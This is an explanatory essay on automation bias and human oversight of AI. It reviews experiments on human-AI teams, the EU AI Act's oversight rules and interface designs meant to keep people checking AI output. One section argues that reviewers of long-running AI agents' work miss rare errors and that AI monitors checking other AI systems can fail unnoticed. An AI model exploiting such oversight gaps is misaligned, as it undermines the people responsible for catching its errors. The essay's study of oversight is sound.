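Many organisations rely on a person to notice and correct an AI system's errors. Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own checking or contrary evidence, can undermine this oversight. In their review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley classed overreliance as misuse and warned that it can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Simkute and colleagues draw on the same research tradition, citing a spacecraft simulator study in which operators followed recommendations without properly assessing them and missed failures.

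Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. For example, a doctor who is right 70 per cent of the time might reach 80 per cent with help from an AI that reaches 85 per cent alone.

The pattern has persisted with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included AI working alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, although this is only a correlation. The researchers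 audited small samples of the agents' work themselves.

These averages undercut the assumption that adding a person to a capable system will generally make its decisions better. They do not show that human oversight is useless, because the experiments mostly measured overall performance, whereas an overseer may be there to stop a rare disaster or to take responsibility. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that their estimates do not measure whether people keep their skills.

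According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

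The AI Act mentions automation bias by name and requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) conclude that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a warning from a software company would not have given the sales representative in the survey more time.

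Tankelevitch and his co-authors make the connection to research on monitoring and complacency themselves. Applying their work to Article 14 is an inference, because they don't make that argument in the ironies paper's diagnosis or in the survey. The inference has limits, since most everyday uses in the survey, such as drafting emails, would not count as high-risk under the Act.

### Does the argument hold for AI agents?

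The survey and the user studies cover assistants that return an answer within seconds or minutes. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They make fewer errors, but their work is harder to follow. Some of the older complaints matter less because an agent working in the background doesn't interrupt anyone's typing, and people write fewer prompts for each piece of finished work.

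Bainbridge's argument, however, may apply better to agents than to chatbots. She warned that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Checking also does less good when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer catches half of all faulty work but wrongly rejects 3 per cent of sound work. If 20 jobs in 100 are faulty, the reviewer catches ten and rejects two or three good ones. If only two are faulty, the reviewer catches one and rejects about three good ones. The review is then worthwhile only if a missed fault does roughly three times as much harm as a needless rejection, even before counting the reviewer's time.

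Reviewers also have less context. A person who asks an assistant for one function at a time sees the program take shape, but has to reconstruct the decisions behind a day's work that arrives all at once. The comparison with control rooms is less exact here, because Bainbridge's operators sometimes had seconds to act, while a reviewer can usually leave an agent's code unused until it has passed its tests. Being able to wait helps less when the agent can send messages or make purchases before anyone reviews them.

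Researchers have not yet measured how fast people who review agents' work lose skill, or whether they still need the same skills. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get so little practice. She also concluded that people could not watch for rare faults unaided, so an automatic alarm would have to do it. Companies can similarly use one AI system to check another's work, but they would still need someone to notice when the checking system stops working, a problem Bainbridge had already raised about alarms.

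## How AI tools could keep people thinking, and whether the designs work

In 2024, Tankelevitch and colleagues proposed two remedies, to strengthen people's metacognition and to reduce the demand on it. Researchers have tested several designs with similar aims, but few of these studies counted the errors that people accepted.

### Two strategies for better tools

Tankelevitch and colleagues suggest strengthening metacognition by supporting planning, self-evaluation and self-management. Planning support helps people set goals and divide up the work. One example is prompt chaining, in which a person splits a job into steps and passes the result of each step to the next. In an earlier study, chaining helped participants "think through the task better". A tool could also warn people that a prompt is too vague before they submit it.

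Self-evaluation support prompts people to consider what they know and how sure they are of it. In one cited experiment, short written prompts of this kind made people less susceptible to realistic but false information. Self-management support concerns timing and workflow. A coding assistant might stay quiet while a programmer is working fluently, then remind them to check its output during a sensitive task. It might also withhold its answer until the person has made a decision alone.

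Explanations and suitable settings serve the other strategy. An explanation could link each part of an output to the part of the prompt that produced it, so that a writer can tell whether a bad paragraph came from a bad instruction. Highlighting the lines of code where a model's confidence is lowest would show a programmer where to look first. But this moves some of the judgment to the system, and a programmer who checks only the highlighted lines will miss any error in a line where the model's confidence was high.

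More settings can help experienced users but burden everyone else. Someone who can adjust how much the output varies may learn which setting suits a task, but must also consider whether the setting caused a bad result. The paper cites a study of programmers in which half never changed a setting, even though many produced insecure code.

### A mock-up with a skip button

The paper illustrates its proposals with mock-ups of existing products. In the ChatGPT mock-up, the user types in a task and the assistant breaks it into steps. The assistant can then give examples of how to tackle each step. For the email to a senior colleague, it might ask what the colleague needs to decide and offer two or three possible answers. A button at the bottom lets the user skip all this.

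The authors added the button to spare people unnecessary effort. But people would rely on their self-confidence to decide whether to press it, and the authors consider that self-confidence unreliable. A writer who wrongly believes the goal is clear will skip the questions. The mock-up for GitHub Copilot has a similar weakness. It prompts programmers to reflect on bugs and on the purpose of their code, but lets them reduce the number of suggestions by setting their own confidence level, so an overconfident programmer would get the least help.

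Tankelevitch and his co-authors warn that the extra questions, sub-goals and explanations all add to people's mental load. They expect better metacognition to save more effort than it takes, but they present this as a hypothesis. They also cite a study in which students benefited most when the prompts were gradually phased out, which gave them time to absorb the strategies.

The authors also warn that a smooth interface could make people overconfident through processing fluency. An assistant that guides people pleasantly through a task may leave them feeling more competent than they are. The authors suggest periodic checks that challenge people's assumptions, and argue that some added effort is justified if it improves metacognition and productivity.

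### From assistant to tool for thought

In *Rethinking AI in Knowledge Work*, a later essay from the Tools for Thought work, Sarkar, Rintel and colleagues ask whether people who generate their reports, analyses and slides are still thinking or "just validating" what a machine has produced. Tankelevitch is fourth of the essay's eight authors. Most of the questions in the 2024 mock-ups help people specify a task or check a result. Sarkar and colleagues also want AI to challenge the substance of the work, for example by pointing out tensions between sources or suggesting another interpretation of the data. The essay mentions prototypes but gives no results for them.

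The essay also raises concerns about memory and about people producing a narrower range of ideas. The first Tools for Thought workshop, held in Yokohama on 26 April 2025, covered these wider concerns and drew 56 attendees and 34 submissions. In their synthesis of the workshop, Tankelevitch and colleagues cover critical thinking, memory and creativity alongside metacognition, and ask which theories and measures the field needs.

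The 2026 workshop's call for specific outcomes matters because "keeping people thinking" could mean catching more errors, remembering more or arguing better, and a design may achieve one without the others.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Cognitive forcing is an interface feature that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. In earlier studies of AI recommendations, it reduced overreliance but often frustrated people, while explanations alone did not always reduce overreliance and could even increase it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on the plans that AI systems now often show before or alongside their work. The team thanks Tankelevitch, who is not an author, for discussions that informed the design.

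The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had produced beforehand. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Participants rated whether the work was ready to use, answered the questions for their group, rated it again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted accepting a faulty plan or draft as overreliance.

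One group had to work out what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

In the study by Ghosh and her co-authors, overreliance was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with the what-if question, and only the difference between these two was statistically significant. Neither question differed clearly from clicking "Proceed", so the difference may come from the what-if question making people worse at spotting errors rather than the assumptions question making them better. The researchers conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively, which goes further than their main results support.

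The main text gives the assumptions group the highest accuracy, but the appendix gives it the lowest adjusted accuracy, 33 per cent against 52 per cent for the control group. The most likely explanation is that the appendix counted wrong judgments instead of right ones. Reversing its figures gives 67 per cent for assumptions, 58 for both questions, 48 for the control group and 42 for what-if, the same order as in the main text. Even with the figures reversed, the appendix is inconsistent about whether the assumptions group did better than the control group. One test shows a clear difference, but another, which corrects for multiple comparisons, does not.

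### Thinking first, then using AI

Another option is to change when people get AI help. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested this with 393 people, who played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated. They had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, and wrote an essay defending their decision. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references and assessments of sources, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

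The researchers randomly assigned people to have a chatbot for the first third of the task, the last third, all of it or none of it. Some people had 10 minutes and others had 30.

When people had 10 minutes, having AI from the start helped. Those with early access scored 3.8 on average and those with continuous access 3.5, compared with 2.8 for those without AI. But when people had 30 minutes, those who began alone tended to write better essays. People who had AI from the start also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. Essays by people who got AI late were less one-sided than those written without AI and contained a similar number of arguments.

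These results support the 2024 paper's suggestion of letting people think before they see AI output, but only when they have enough time. A worker with ten minutes to prepare for a meeting may do better to start with the AI. The experiment provides little evidence about overreliance because the chatbot was generally accurate, so participants had few errors to catch. In testing, the researchers found no case of it misrepresenting the documents.

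A school experiment found a similar result for memory. Tankelevitch is listed eleventh of twelve authors on *Effects of LLM Use and Note-Taking On Reading Comprehension and Memory*, by Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues. According to the researchers' Schools Week article, *Note taking is still king but can AI help kids understand context*, more than 400 students at seven secondary schools in England studied two short history passages. They used a chatbot for one passage and took notes on the other, either alone or with the chatbot's help. They took a test three days later.

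The Doctor Will See You Now reports that students understood and remembered more when they took notes, with or without a chatbot, than when they used the chatbot alone. Schools may therefore not need to ban chatbots to protect learning, as long as students also do some of the work themselves. Like the essay experiment, this one measured learning, not whether students accepted false answers.

### Reminding people of their goals

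*Are We On Track?* (Chen, Scott and colleagues, 2025) compared a gentle reminder with an interruption in meetings. Tankelevitch shares equal credit with the first author, Xinyue Chen. Fifteen professionals watched recordings of their own meetings with each prototype added. The reminder displayed the meeting's goals and topics in a sidebar, with coloured bands linking them. The interruption put a question on the screen if nobody had set a clear goal within five minutes or if the discussion drifted. Attendees could then vote to stop and reflect, agree but carry on, or disagree.

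Only four of the 12 recorded meetings had clearly stated goals, so there was a real problem to address. The question prototype often led 13 of the 15 participants to begin by asking what they were trying to achieve, while the sidebar prototype led 10 to begin by interpreting the goals the AI had listed instead of coming up with their own. A display meant to support reflection can thus do some of the reflecting for people, although a few participants noticed goals that the AI had missed.

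Participants watched past meetings, so they could only say what they would have done. The study didn't test whether either prototype helped anyone catch a mistake.

### The experiment at Gap Inc.

The largest workplace test that Tankelevitch has co-authored took place at the clothing retailer Gap Inc. In Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, 388 employees worked in 194 pairs and then alone, all with access to Microsoft Copilot. For the first task, the researchers randomly assigned half the pairs to meet on Microsoft Teams, talk through a plan for adopting AI in their department, and have Copilot draft the plan from the transcript. The other pairs could work however they liked.

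For the individual task, employees wrote a response to concerns about AI at the company. Those from the protocol group were first trained to treat AI as a "thought partner" and give it context and feedback over several exchanges. The rest had standard training on Copilot's features. An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the documents.

| | Usual methods, standard training | Joint protocol, "thought partner" training |
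|---|---|---|
| Pairs that produced a plan | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average plan score, out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| People who produced an individual document | 123 of 194 | 87 of 194 |
| Average individual score, out of 20 | 17.3 | 18.1 |
| Perfect scores among those documents | 62% | 77% |
| Perfect scores among everyone assigned | 39% | 35% |

People who used the joint protocol produced much worse plans than those who didn't. But they all worked in the afternoon and everyone else worked in the morning, so differences between the sessions could also have affected the results. Farach and colleagues calculate that afternoon tiredness would have to be about three times as harmful as the largest effects in earlier research to explain the whole gap. They concede that other differences, such as a slower network, could have contributed.

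Of the 165 people in that group who reported what happened, only 37 followed the protocol by meeting their partner and using Copilot together. Another 77 could not meet their partner, and 51 met but did not use Copilot together. Among pairs that produced a plan, those who followed the protocol scored about the same as those who could not meet, 12.5 against 12.3. The low scores may therefore be due as much to difficulties that afternoon as to the drafting method. The AI grader also tended to give higher scores to longer documents, and adjusting for length cuts the gap between the two main groups from 5.0 points to 3.3.

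The evidence for the training is weaker. The difference in average individual scores was not statistically significant. Average scores had little room to improve because 68 per cent of documents had a perfect score. The researchers compared perfect scores only after seeing this. More than half of the people who had the "thought partner" training submitted nothing. If the weaker writers dropped out, the remaining documents would look better even if the training did nothing. When everyone assigned to each group is counted, slightly fewer people with the training produced a perfect document.

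Even a clear result would not have shown whether the training reduced overreliance, because someone could get a perfect score by accepting everything Copilot wrote, as long as the text was good. The researchers planted no errors and did not record which suggestions people rejected. The experiment therefore only weakly supports Tankelevitch's statement to Fortune that AI works best as a thought partner.

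### Will people accept the extra effort?

One objection to all these designs is that people dislike friction and will find a way around it. The experiments partly avoided this problem by giving people little choice. Ghosh's participants could not continue until they had answered, and Zhi's could not open the chatbot until the researchers allowed it. Office workers, however, can usually open another AI tool in a new tab.

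People seem willing to tolerate some friction. Ghosh's participants had to examine only one assumption per task, but on average they examined more. In separate interviews with 12 people, only two said they would rather have no such questions in their everyday tools. However, these were paid volunteers in a one-hour study, and people might feel differently after answering the same question many times.

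What people like is also a poor guide to what helps them:

| Design | Measured effect | How people felt |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions question | Fewer errors accepted than with the what-if question, but no clear gain over no question | Less mentally demanding than answering both questions |
| Both questions | No clear gain over no question | More helpful than either question alone |
| AI late in a 30-minute task | Less one-sided essays than without AI | Ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed |
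| Notes, with or without a chatbot | Better understanding and recall than with a chatbot alone | Students enjoyed the chatbot |
| Meeting reminders | Not measured | Goals felt clearer, but questions could disrupt the conversation |
| Joint drafting protocol | Lower scores and fewer documents | No clear difference in their experience of the task |
| "Thought partner" training | No clear difference in average score | More willing to experiment with AI, though probably because they were recovering from a frustrating first task |

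Only Ghosh and her colleagues measured how often people accepted faulty AI output, so theirs is the only direct evidence here on overreliance. A company that chose among their designs by user ratings would probably pick the one that combined both questions, which people rated highest but which did not clearly reduce errors.

Friction may be easier to accept if it appears only during sensitive tasks, as the 2024 paper suggests. The tool would then have to recognise such tasks without relying on the user's view of the stakes, because people who wrongly think a task is trivial need the reminder most.
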